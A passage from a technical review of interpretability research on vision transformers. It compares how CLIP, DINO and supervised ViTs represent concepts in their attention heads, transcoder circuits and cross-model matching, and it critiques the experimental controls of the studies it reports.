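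The weights in the published examples allow a rough check on how well the concepts describe each direction. All the vectors have length 1, so in a least-squares fit of this kind, the cosine between the direction and the fitted combination equals the combination's length, which can't exceed the sum of the weights. For the red direction, the weights add up to 0.91, so the five concepts may describe it well. For a direction in layer 21 named "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california", they add up to only 0.49. These concepts therefore account for at most a quarter of the direction's squared length in CLIP's text space, even though they look like a good description.

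TextSpan and SITH largely agree about the heads that both papers describe, although one method uses outputs and the other uses weights:

| Layer and head | Texts chosen by TextSpan | Concepts chosen by SITH |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | Ocean beach; San Diego; Catalina Island |
| 22, 2 | Urban park; home interior; subway station | Hotel suite; outdoor concert; roadside trees |
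| 22, 3 | Legs; jacket; helmet; scarf | Pullover sweater; shirt arm; backpack |

The agreement makes it unlikely that the themes come only from the choice of images. It can't rule out errors that the two methods share, since both rely on CLIP's text encoder.

Similar heads also appear in other image-text models. *From Weights to Concepts* finds colour heads in ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and location heads in ViT-H/14 and MobileCLIP, which has a different architecture and training recipe. This is a step towards matching concepts between models, but it relies on the heads' names rather than their responses to the same images. All these models learned from captions, so they can't show whether a model trained on class labels would develop the same heads.

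### Removing the named directions

If the names are right, removing the directions named for a concept should change behaviour that depends on that concept. *From Weights to Concepts* tested this on Waterbirds. A language model rated how strongly each of the 4,096 modes in the last four layers related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular values of the relevant modes to zero.

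| Change to OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random modes removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Location heads from TextSpan set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Location modes from SITH removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random control makes this good evidence that the modes carry information about backgrounds and that the model uses it. It is weaker evidence that editing modes works better than editing heads, because TextSpan's original experiment reached 72.9% in the worst group, slightly above SITH's result, by replacing heads with their averages instead of zero. Computing those averages requires images, however.

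Other edits had small effects. Strengthening modes related to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft, while random rescaling lowered it slightly in each case. Suppressing modes related to unsafe content barely changed how often an unsafe text query retrieved the safe image (29.3% before and 29.5% after). The rate is 46.3% for Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose. The unsafe concepts may depend on parts of the network outside these modes, or the names given to these modes may be less accurate.

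### Models without a text encoder

None of these methods applies directly to DeiT or DINO. We can isolate a head's contribution in either model, but the contribution is in that model's own coordinates, so its dot product with a CLIP text vector is meaningless. A supervised ViT has a classifier with one vector per class, which can be used to describe a head as "dining table" or "red wolf" but not as "striped" or "outdoors". DINO and MoCo v3 have no named outputs.

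Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, get around this by learning a translation. They first split a model's final image vector into direct contributions $c_i$. For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, these are 65 contributions from late heads and feedforward steps, plus a remainder for everything earlier. Each contribution gets its own linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space, and training minimises

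$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I \rVert_F ,$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The first term makes the translated contributions add up to something that points the same way as CLIP's vector. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Balasubramanian and colleagues want a component's dominant feature to remain dominant after translation, and they prove that only rotations, possibly with one common rescaling, preserve the order of lengths both within and between components.

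They found that one component often responds to several features and that several components often share one, so they score each pair of component and feature instead of giving every head a single name. To score "pattern", for example, they take the text vectors for "spotted pattern", "striped pattern" and similar phrases, and turn them into a set of orthogonal directions $b$. The score is the average over $b$ of

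$$\mathrm{corr}\Big(b \cdot f_i(c_i),\;\; b \cdot \sum_m f_m(c_m)\Big),$$

with each correlation taken over ImageNet images. A component scores highly when its output rises and falls with the whole translated representation along those directions.

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the models' behaviour in two experiments. They first replaced layers with their averages one by one, starting from the end, and measured ImageNet accuracy. Then, on their own version of Waterbirds, they selected the ten components of each model that scored highly for location but not for birds, and replaced them with their averages.

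| Model | Accuracy as late layers are removed | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Gradual decline | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| DINO | Gradual decline | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| DINOv2 | Rapid fall to zero | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| CLIP | Rapid fall to zero | 50.7 | 74.4 |

In the first result, the models group by training data rather than by objective. DeiT and DINO, both trained on ImageNet, seem to spread the information needed to recognise its classes over many layers. CLIP and DINOv2, trained on other images, depend heavily on their last few layers. Swin and MaxViT, two supervised models with other architectures, were also trained on ImageNet and also declined gradually.

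On Waterbirds, every model improved in its worst group, which suggests that each has late components that carry information about the background and that the scores can be used to find them. CLIP gained the most but also had the most room to improve, and its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 92.0% to 81.4%. The table doesn't include a control with random components, and random heads produced part of the gain in TextSpan's version of this test, so some of the improvement here may be unrelated to location. Even if all of it is related to location, that category is broad, and the components in DeiT and CLIP could represent it through different concepts, such as water in one model and open sky in the other.

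### Does the translation make other models look like CLIP?

The maps are trained to reproduce CLIP's image vectors, so they may label a head with CLIP's concept instead of the head's own. Suppose a head in DeiT recognises Dalmatians as a breed and would respond just as strongly to one without spots. If CLIP's vectors for Dalmatians have a strong "spotted" component, training can reduce the loss by turning the head's Dalmatian direction towards "spotted". The head then gets a high score for pattern, which wrongly suggests that DeiT shares this concept with CLIP.

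The penalty on the maps only partly addresses this. A rotation can't create variation that a component lacks, but it can turn any direction into any other. Each component also has its own map, so two heads that write the same direction could get different names.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a check with DeiT, whose classifier provides names without translation. They ran TextSpan on each component twice, once with the classifier's class vectors and once with CLIP's text vectors for the same class names after translation, and compared the top ten names.

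| Translation | Share of names that match exactly | Cosine distance from CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps without the penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Choosing ten of the 1,000 classes at random would give a share of about 0.01, so the translation preserves some of the original meaning. But even with the best method, fewer than two in ten names match those that DeiT's own classifier would give. Some mismatches are harmless, such as naming one piece of furniture instead of another, and CLIP's vector for a class name need not correspond exactly to DeiT's classifier.

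Balasubramanian and colleagues also argue that the specialisation exists before translation. They used the scores to choose components, then searched for similar images with those components' untranslated outputs. For a leopard-print handbag, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. The translation can't have produced these similarities, which supports their argument. However, they adjusted the number of components for each image until the results looked right, so the examples are more illustrations than tests.

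Artificial heads could serve as a control for the bias. The 12 heads in a layer of DeiT together write a vector of 768 numbers. We could divide this space at random into 12 orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions and treat the part of the vector in each subspace as the output of one artificial head. These heads would add up to the same total as the real ones, but their boundaries would be arbitrary. If newly trained maps gave them scores as specialised as those of the real heads, the specialisation would come from the translation. Training and scoring should also use different images, because the published maps appear to have used the ImageNet validation images for both.

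Centred kernel alignment could reveal another kind of distortion, in which the map stretches some features and shrinks others to fit CLIP. Rotations do not change this measure, so if the similarity between a DeiT component and a CLIP component increased after translation, the map must have distorted the features in this way. The measure would not detect the Dalmatian problem, which a rotation alone can cause, so both controls are necessary.

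### Comparing heads by their principal components

Researchers can also compare some properties of heads without naming any concepts. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which each head's output varies most across images. It covers five ViT-L models: CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (another image-text model), a supervised ViT and DINOv2.

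On 80,000 ImageNet images, the first principal component explained about half of the variance in the outputs of heads in early layers and about 10% in late ones. The number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance grew steadily with depth. An estimate of dimensionality that allows for curved structure rose through the first half of the network and then fell, so the outputs of late heads seem to lie on low-dimensional but curved surfaces. All five models showed this pattern, which is a similarity between supervised and contrastive models only in the shape of the outputs.

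The first principal component of a head can be enough to name its concept. In OpenCLIP, Basile and colleagues chose texts to fit only the first component of each late head and compared them with the texts TextSpan chose for the whole head. The two lists were extremely similar for the head that TextSpan associates with letters. They differed substantially for some others, so the role of those heads must involve several components.

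They then asked whether a head keeps the same role on different kinds of images. For each head, they compared the principal components on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets, including sketches, satellite images, handwritten digits and random noise. The measure pairs up the most similar components one by one. If the $n$th pair has cosine $\cos\theta_n$ and weights $a_n$ and $b_n$ for the strength of the two components, its contribution is $s_n = a_n b_n \cos\theta_n$, and the similarity is

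$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (\alpha_n \beta_n)^2}} ,$$

where $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ are the same two sets of weights in their original order. Early heads had nearly identical components on all the datasets. In late layers, a few heads stood out for each dataset, and their names made sense. A head for numbers was highly active on both datasets of digits, and a head for shades of grey differed greatly between ImageNet photographs and sketches.

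The order of the datasets, from most to least like ImageNet, was almost the same in every model, with an average correlation of 0.97 between models. This doesn't show that the models have similar heads. The scores are averaged over all of a model's heads, and almost any competent vision model would score photographs of scenery as more like ImageNet than digits or noise, so two models could have a correlation of 0.97 without a single head in common. The measure also can't compare heads directly between models, because it takes cosines between directions and each model has its own coordinates.

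In the image-text models, a small number of heads can match the full model's accuracy. Basile and colleagues kept only the 5% of OpenCLIP's heads that did best on each task, about 19 of 384, and removed everything else. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 73%, compared with 70% for the full model and 33% for random heads. Accuracy rose from 54% to 85% on handwritten digits, presumably because other heads add information unrelated to digits, but fell from 74% to 71% on scenes. They chose the heads using labelled examples, but choosing them without labels worked nearly as well on average (71%).

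*From Weights to Concepts* uses a version of the same similarity measure in a comparison closer to that between contrastive and supervised training. It fine-tuned CLIP to classify flowers, pets and birds, and compared the directions that each head writes before and after. These directions can be compared because the fine-tuned model inherits CLIP's coordinates. They hardly changed, and most of the small changes related to the new task, with names such as "alpine flowers". Training on labels can therefore make use of concepts that a contrastive model already writes. But the fine-tuning lasted only ten epochs and changed only the value and output weights of the last four layers, so a model trained on labels from the start could still write in quite different directions.

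## Comparing networks of concepts across layers

Methods that label each attention head's output separately don't show how a model builds one concept out of others, such as a cat's face out of eyes and whiskers. Chen and colleagues study this with concept circuits, which are networks whose nodes are learned features and whose edges measure how strongly a feature in one layer promotes a feature in a later one. They built these networks for CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT-B/16, then used summary statistics to compare where the strong edges lie. They didn't match concepts one to one between models.

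### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates a feedforward step. It reads the step's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few learned vectors. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer also help to predict the feedforward outputs of all later layers. With $x^l$ as the input to the feedforward step in layer $l$, the features $z^l$ and the predicted output $\hat y^l$ are

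$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} z^{l'} .$$

The function $\phi$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error for all layers together, plus a penalty on active features.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each model on ImageNet images, using both patch tokens and class tokens. Each layer has 6,144 features, of which about 35 are active at a time. To interpret a feature, they looked at the images that activated it most. In CLIP, for example, a photograph of a school bus activates features for "blue" and "grid" in early layers, then features for wheels and windows, and finally one for school buses.

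### From weights to edges

An active feature $s$ adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream, and a later feature $t$ reads the stream with its encoder vector. The raw weight of the edge between them is therefore a dot product:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l \in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle ,$$

where $L_{st}$ contains the layers between the two features. Thousands of features share 768 dimensions, so two features that hardly ever occur together can still have a large dot product. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight by how often both features are active:

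$$\hat w_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(a_s > 0)\,\mathbf 1(a_t > 0)\big]\; w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations. Suppose that "fur" has a raw weight of 1 to "dog", and "harbour" has a raw weight of 3 to "dog". If fur and dog are active together in 4% of cases, and harbour and dog in 0.1%, the corrected weights are 0.04 and 0.003.

Chen and colleagues describe the resulting network as independent of the input. This is true of the raw weights, but the corrected weights depend on the images used to measure the co-activation rates. The corrected weights also tend to be larger for features that are active often. If one model's late features were active twice as often as another's, its late edges would look stronger even if the raw weights were the same.

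The main problem for a study of attention is that each edge follows a path within a single token. When a cat's eye and whiskers lie in different patches, an attention head has to combine the information, and no edge represents that head. The features still reflect attention indirectly, because each feedforward step reads tokens that attention has just updated. Leaving out the heads may miss a lot in CLIP, where Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direct feedforward contributions to the image vector hardly affect accuracy. CLIP's feedforward steps seem to matter mainly through what they supply to later heads.

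### Removing the strongest concepts

To validate the networks, Chen and colleagues randomly chose 50 ImageNet classes. For each class, they set the ten upstream concepts with the largest corrected weights to their average activations and measured classification accuracy. As controls, they chose the ten concepts at random, by raw weight alone, or by co-activation alone.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
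|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Largest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Highest co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Largest corrected weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The corrected weights pick out the most important concepts in all three models. The random control is weak because ten random features will include no active ones about 94% of the time if 35 of 6,144 features are active on a token. The co-activation control is fairer because it removes concepts that are often active. Removing the concepts picked out by the corrected weights lowers accuracy by 0.28 more than this control does in CLIP, 0.10 more in DINO and 0.18 more in the supervised model.

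Random removal raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66, which Chen and colleagues don't explain. If an intervention that should do almost nothing can change accuracy by 0.06, we shouldn't rely on differences of that size elsewhere in the table, such as the 0.05 between corrected and raw weights in DINO.

The test also removes whole concepts rather than single edges, so it shows that the chosen concepts matter for the class, but they could affect it through routes other than those edges. The larger drop in CLIP does not show that CLIP depends on fewer concepts, because the dictionaries may describe CLIP better. Chen and colleagues tuned the dictionary size and sparsity penalty on CLIP with 32-pixel patches, then used the same settings for every model.

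### The three-model comparison

To compare the models, Chen and colleagues combined the edges between each pair of layers, which reduces each network to a graph of layers. The table separates what they observed from how they explain it. (Dense prediction means tasks such as segmentation, which need an output for every location.)

| Model | Where the strong connections lie | Proposed explanation |
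|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Among deep layers, with relatively weak connections in the middle | High-level concepts help CLIP to generalise |
| DINO | Between shallow and middle layers | Colours and textures help DINO with dense prediction |
| Supervised ViT | Mostly between adjacent layers | Features develop gradually, so easy classes can appear before the last layer |

They also extracted a smaller network for the class "cat" from each model. They started from the last-layer features most active on cat images and repeatedly added the earlier features with the strongest edges to those already chosen. In the supervised model, a "cat" concept appears as early as layer 8, which they cite as an example of early development.

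Chen and colleagues didn't test any of the explanations. They could have weakened CLIP's deep connections and measured how well it generalised, or compared several models that share an objective but differ in how well they generalise. With only one checkpoint per objective, any difference between the networks could be used to explain any difference in performance. The explanation for DINO fits poorly with the video test of Walmer and colleagues, in which DINO's patch tokens carried object outlines best in the last layer.

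*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) describes images optimised to activate single features, along with the ImageNet photographs that activate those features most. Deep CLIP features responded to categories of objects, such as those connected with music, while deep features in ViTs trained as classifiers detected single objects or common backgrounds. This difference in the concepts themselves fits the idea that learning from captions requires broader categories than learning from class labels does. But these examples don't establish how common either type of feature is.

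The layer graphs can't show whether the models share concepts, because models with different concepts can have identical totals. Totals can also differ when concepts are shared, for example if both models link fur to dogs, but one does so between layers 3 and 4 and the other between layers 9 and 10. Each model has its own dictionary, so feature 500 in CLIP is unrelated to feature 500 in the supervised ViT, and finding counterparts requires a separate matching step.

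### How far the layer totals depend on the dictionary

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested how well a cross-layer transcoder's predictions can replace CLIP's feedforward steps. They replaced more and more steps, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. They also trained ordinary transcoders, whose features predict only their own layer's output. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for CLIP with 32-pixel patches, which scores 80.42% with no steps replaced.

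| Steps replaced | Cross-layer, class token only (%) | Cross-layer, all tokens (%) | Single-layer, all tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 80.72 | 80.58 | 80.74 |
| Last 5 | 80.72 | 80.44 | 80.02 |
| Last 9 | 80.78 | 75.36 | 76.54 |
| All 12 | 80.86 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

The transcoder works well in late layers but less well for patch tokens in early ones. The drop in performance was smaller with 16-pixel patches, where replacing all steps for all tokens reduced it from 84.34% to 80.94%. Connections among early layers, which are prominent in DINO's graph, may therefore be the least reliable part of the comparison, although Chatzoudis and colleagues tested only CLIP.

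The last column raises another problem. Single-layer transcoders do about as well as cross-layer ones, so links across layers aren't necessary for good predictions. Suppose a token contains "fur" from layer 3 onwards. A cross-layer transcoder could predict the feedforward output in layer 8 from the fur feature in layer 3, or from a second fur feature in layer 8. The predictions would be equally good, but only the first solution gives the layer 3 feature a decoder vector for layer 8. So whether a network appears to have long-range or adjacent connections could depend partly on which solution training happens to find. Training several transcoders on the same model would show how much the layer graph varies.

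Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features contribute to later predictions in CLIP. For patch tokens, most of the contribution came from the layer itself, while for the class token it came from many earlier layers. A graph that pools both kinds of token could therefore hide the class token's dependence on earlier layers. Patch tokens would dominate such a graph because there are many more of them, even though their feedforward outputs in CLIP's last layer have no effect on the image vector.

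### Tracing credit back from the output

A study of CLIP with a different measure found the strongest activity much earlier in the network. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked how models recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as anger in a drawing of a face and fire. They trained single-layer transcoders on a version of CLIP and on DINOv2. The weight of an edge for a given image is

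$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} ,$$

the source's activation times the sensitivity of the target to it. (Chen and colleagues use the same formula for networks that describe a single image.) Ding and colleagues then give the predicted concept a credit of 1 and pass it backwards along the positive edges, dividing each feature's credit among its sources in proportion to the weights.

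In CLIP, this credit peaked in layers 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 and fell sharply after layer 6. This seems to conflict with the dense deep connections that Chen and colleagues found, but the results can both be right. The studies used different CLIP checkpoints and kinds of images, and the credit measure tends to favour early layers. For example, if the output draws equally on one feature in layer 10 and one in layer 5, each gets a credit of 0.5. If both of those features draw only on one feature in layer 0, that feature gets a credit of 1.

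DINOv2 and CLIP showed broadly the same pattern across layers, with the share of object-like and abstract features growing with depth. They differed on icons that contain written words. CLIP had a distinct route from visual features such as strokes to features for text, and this route was much weaker in DINOv2. Captions often repeat words visible in an image, so training CLIP on them would favour recognising text. This comparison is more informative than the layer totals because both models received the same icons with the same concept labels. However, it compares only types of concept and doesn't include a supervised model.

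### Networks built from the residual stream

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2 with registers. They applied sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, to the residual stream, so the features include what both attention and the feedforward steps have added. They calculated the edges from gradients that pass through both parts of a layer and averaged each feature over all tokens. The resulting networks of concepts therefore include the effects of attention, but don't show which head or which pair of patches was responsible.

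For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people inspected 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories such as colour, line, texture, position and object. In the supervised model, colour and line features were more common in early layers and object features in deeper ones. The appendices report similar proportions for CLIP and DINOv2. In all three models, features for lines at different angles combine into features for curves, and simple position features combine into broader ones. This is evidence that supervised and contrastive models build some of the same early visual concepts in similar ways. Tartaglini and Lepori similarly found that both kinds of model have attention heads sensitive to continuous outlines.

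The evidence about later layers is less specific. For pairs of images, Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between each image's 100 most important features in each layer. The overlap increased in later layers for images of the same class under all three objectives, and stayed low for images of different classes. Any model that recognises the classes would probably show this pattern, whichever concepts it used. The networks also differed in how faithfully they accounted for the models' class scores, with 94.1% for the supervised ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, so more of CLIP's computation is missing from its network. Since edges run only between adjacent layers, the method can't show whether CLIP has unusually many long-range connections.

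Some of the supervised model's concepts appear in both kinds of dictionary. Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that the model relies on graffiti to recognise freight cars and on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. Earlier work had already identified these shortcuts, so this wasn't a blind test, but the overlap suggests that the features don't depend entirely on the choice of dictionary. Neither group checked whether CLIP also links graffiti to freight cars.

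The published networks for later layers mostly show different objects for different models. For a tabby cat, the supervised ViT combines whiskers and eyes into a cat's face, then adds stripes and fur. DINOv2 also uses fur, eyes and whiskers for a hare. The CLIP examples are a mobile phone, a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope. Running the supervised model and CLIP on the same photographs of tabby cats would be a simple way to start looking for shared concepts.

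## Testing whether two models use the same concepts

We could show the supervised model and CLIP the same photographs of tabby cats to see which of their features seem to correspond, but features can look alike without representing the same concept. To test whether they do, we need a measure of how well a direction in one model matches a direction in the other. Cosine similarity can compare two directions within one model, but it is meaningless between models.

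### Why a cosine doesn't work

If we swap the first two coordinates of a trained ViT's residual stream and change every weight that reads or writes them to match, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. But if the fur direction was $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ before the swap, it is now $(0, 1, 0, \dots)$, and the cosine between the two is 0. The random starting weights of a training run determine many choices like the order of these coordinates, so two networks could learn identical concepts and have unrelated directions for them. If the networks' widths differ, as with ViT-B (768 coordinates) and ViT-L (1,024), we can't calculate the cosine at all.

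However, both models can process the same images. Let $f_a(p)$ be the response of direction $a$ in one model to patch $p$, and $g_b(p)$ the response of direction $b$ in the other. Over many patches, the correlation

$$C_{ab} = \mathrm{corr}_p\big(f_a(p),\, g_b(p)\big)$$

doesn't depend on either model's coordinates. CKA avoids the coordinates too, but it gives one number for two whole sets of vectors and no pairs of concepts.

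*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an early example of matching through shared images, compared the activation maps of single units on 1,600 generated images and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours. A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), shows such pairs between OpenCLIP and DiT, a transformer that generates images. These pairs show that some features recur across models, but they don't measure how much of each model has no counterpart.

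Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) warn in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that two concepts can share their top images but have uncorrelated responses to everything else. A test should therefore correlate responses over all patches, not just compare the top images.

### Assigning pairs one to one

Suppose we have three concepts from each model, with these invented correlations:

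| | Contrastive 1 | Contrastive 2 | Contrastive 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Supervised 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Supervised 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A greedy method starts with the highest value, 0.80, which rules out the rest of the first row and column. It then takes 0.30, leaving only 0.20 for the second supervised concept, so the total is 1.3. The best assignment leaves out the 0.80 and totals $0.70 + 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.75$, a mean of 0.583. Taking the highest value in each row would give 1.85, but this counts the first contrastive concept twice and omits the second. With thousands of concepts there are far too many assignments to check one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

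A mean of 0.583 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score and what the best achievable score is. With a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.70, the models reach

$$\frac{0.583 - 0.10}{0.70 - 0.10} \approx 0.81$$

or about 81% of the achievable agreement. Greedy matching would have given 56%. The average also hides the third pair, which reaches only 33%.

We can estimate the floor by shuffling the images for one model, so that its responses to one photograph are compared with the other model's responses to a different photograph, and then running the assignment again. We rerun the assignment because choosing the best pairs from thousands of random correlations produces a positive mean by itself. It is best to shuffle whole images and leave each patch in its place, so that two concepts that both respond to the top of the frame still correlate. The floor then includes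 correlation due to position, and any correlation above it must involve content.

### Ceilings from retrained models

To estimate the ceiling on agreement, we can train two copies of a model with the same objective and data but different random seeds, then compare their concepts. If these copies disagree, we can't attribute a similar level of disagreement between a supervised and a contrastive model to their objectives.

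Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how closely attention heads match across copies of the same small language model. They trained up to 50 copies of each architecture, gave them the same 100 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity between the heads' attention maps. The maps can be compared directly because their entries refer to the same pairs of words in every copy. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. If heads in the middle of a supervised and a contrastive ViT agreed at 0.65, and those in ViTs trained with the same objective agreed at 0.70, the objective would have made little difference.

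The ceiling also depends on how the models are trained and tested, so one measured with a particular training recipe or set of inputs may be wrong for another. Bali and colleagues found that heads were more stable with a form of weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and less stable on longer prompts. Heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their own layer more than heads in the middle layers did. Some of the apparent stability of these early and late heads may come from having many similar heads to match with, especially as the method lets several heads match the same one.

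Matching attention heads between two models by their position in the network would be a mistake. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous word in separately trained copies of the language model Pythia. These heads formed at similar times in training but at different positions, so head 4 of layer 6 in one copy may not have the same function as the head at that position in another.

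The two objectives may also have different ceilings. If retrained supervised models agree with each other at 0.8 and retrained contrastive ones at 0.6, a reasonable ceiling for agreement between a supervised and a contrastive model is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.69$. Psychologists use the same correction when they correlate two unreliable tests.

### Both ends of a query-key mode

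A singular mode links a query direction to a key direction, so a match requires agreement at both ends. For mode $a$ in one model and mode $b$ in the other, let $C^Q_{ab}$ be the correlation between their query responses and $C^K_{ab}$ the correlation between their key responses. Multiplying the two is a natural way to combine them, because a mode's contribution to an attention score is itself a product of a query response and a key response. If we centre the responses and draw the attending and attended patches independently, the correlation between the two modes' contributions is exactly

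$$C^Q_{ab}\, C^K_{ab} .$$

Suppose the first model has a mode in which fish attend to people. The table compares it with four invented modes from a second model:

| Mode in the second model | Query correlation | Key correlation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish attend to people | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| The same, with both signs reversed | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Fish attend to water | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
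| Fish attend less to people | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.64 |

Averaging the correlations would give fish-to-water a respectable 0.45. The product gives it 0.08, and also handles the arbitrary sign of a mode correctly.

Two heads could compute the same attention scores from modes that don't match, because singular vectors depend on each model's own geometry and can blend features. Correlating the heads' complete tables of attention scores is a useful check, since the scores don't depend on how we decompose the matrices. If the tables agree but the modes don't, the heads relate the same patches, and comparing modes alone would have missed this.

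No published study appears to have matched query-key modes one to one between models trained with different objectives. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports only summary statistics for the modes of a supervised ViT and DINOv2. *Objects as Addresses* comes closer, because it uses one rule to select a head in each model and applies the same intervention to all of them. However, the rule selected the supervised model's main head in only 8% of 1,000 random re-splits of the images. A match based on one head per model can therefore depend heavily on the choice of images.

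### Universal dimensions in 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) applied one-to-one matching to features in general on a much larger scale in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which covered 162 networks, including 51 transformers. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took each network's representation from the layer before its output.

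They first calculated how similar each network considers every pair of photographs, which gives a table $S$ with no trace of the network's coordinates. They then looked for 50 non-negative dimensions that reproduce the table:

$$S \approx W W^\top, \qquad W \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $W$ lists how strongly every photograph belongs to one dimension, such as "animals" or "red things". The rows refer to the same photographs in every network, so the columns can be compared directly. Mahner and colleagues matched columns between networks with the Hungarian algorithm, using the squared cosine as the score, and corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average score over the other 161 networks.

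The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The study treats universality as a matter of degree, so it doesn't report what percentage of dimensions are universal. In 80% of the networks, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter, so most networks combine widely shared dimensions with idiosyncratic ones. The highest score is 64% of a ceiling of 0.84, which comes from repeated runs on the same model. These runs seem to be repeated factorisations of one trained network, since the networks were existing checkpoints. A ceiling from retrained networks would probably be lower, and the shared dimensions would then look closer to complete agreement.

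People who looked at the top images for each dimension found the more universal dimensions easier to interpret. They could see no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions concerned a kind of object or a mixture of object and appearance. But a dimension's universality was almost uncorrelated with its importance for reproducing a network's similarity table (the correlation was 0.01), so a large part of each network's representation may have no nameable counterpart in other networks.

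Mahner and colleagues also compared networks that differ mainly in their objective:

| Objectives compared | Networks | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tasks such as recognising objects, estimating depth and removing noise | 23 ResNet-50s | Clear: highest for recognition tasks |
| "Contrastive" and other self-supervised methods | 10 ResNet-50s | "Contrastive" higher, but not significantly (p = 0.065) |
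| SimCLR, CLIP, and a combination of the two (SLIP) | 9 ViTs | CLIP lower, but not significantly (p = 0.43) |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and SimCLR is a contrastive method that uses two views of an image. The "contrastive" group in the second row includes several methods that don't use negatives. The study concludes that no single design choice explains universality. This is reasonable for the whole collection, but the last two comparisons are too small to rule out a considerable effect. In the third, the training objective accounted for an estimated 38% of the variance, but nine networks weren't enough to distinguish this from chance. None of the comparisons directly compares training on class labels with contrastive training.

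Universality scores also can't show whether two objectives lead to the same concepts, because they are averages over all networks. Suppose half the networks are supervised and half are contrastive. A dimension that matches every other network at 0.3 has a universality of 0.3, but a dimension that matches at 0.6 within its own group and at 0 in the other also has a universality of about 0.3. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions for all 162 networks, so comparing the matching scores within and between the two groups could distinguish these cases without further training.

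### One dictionary for three models

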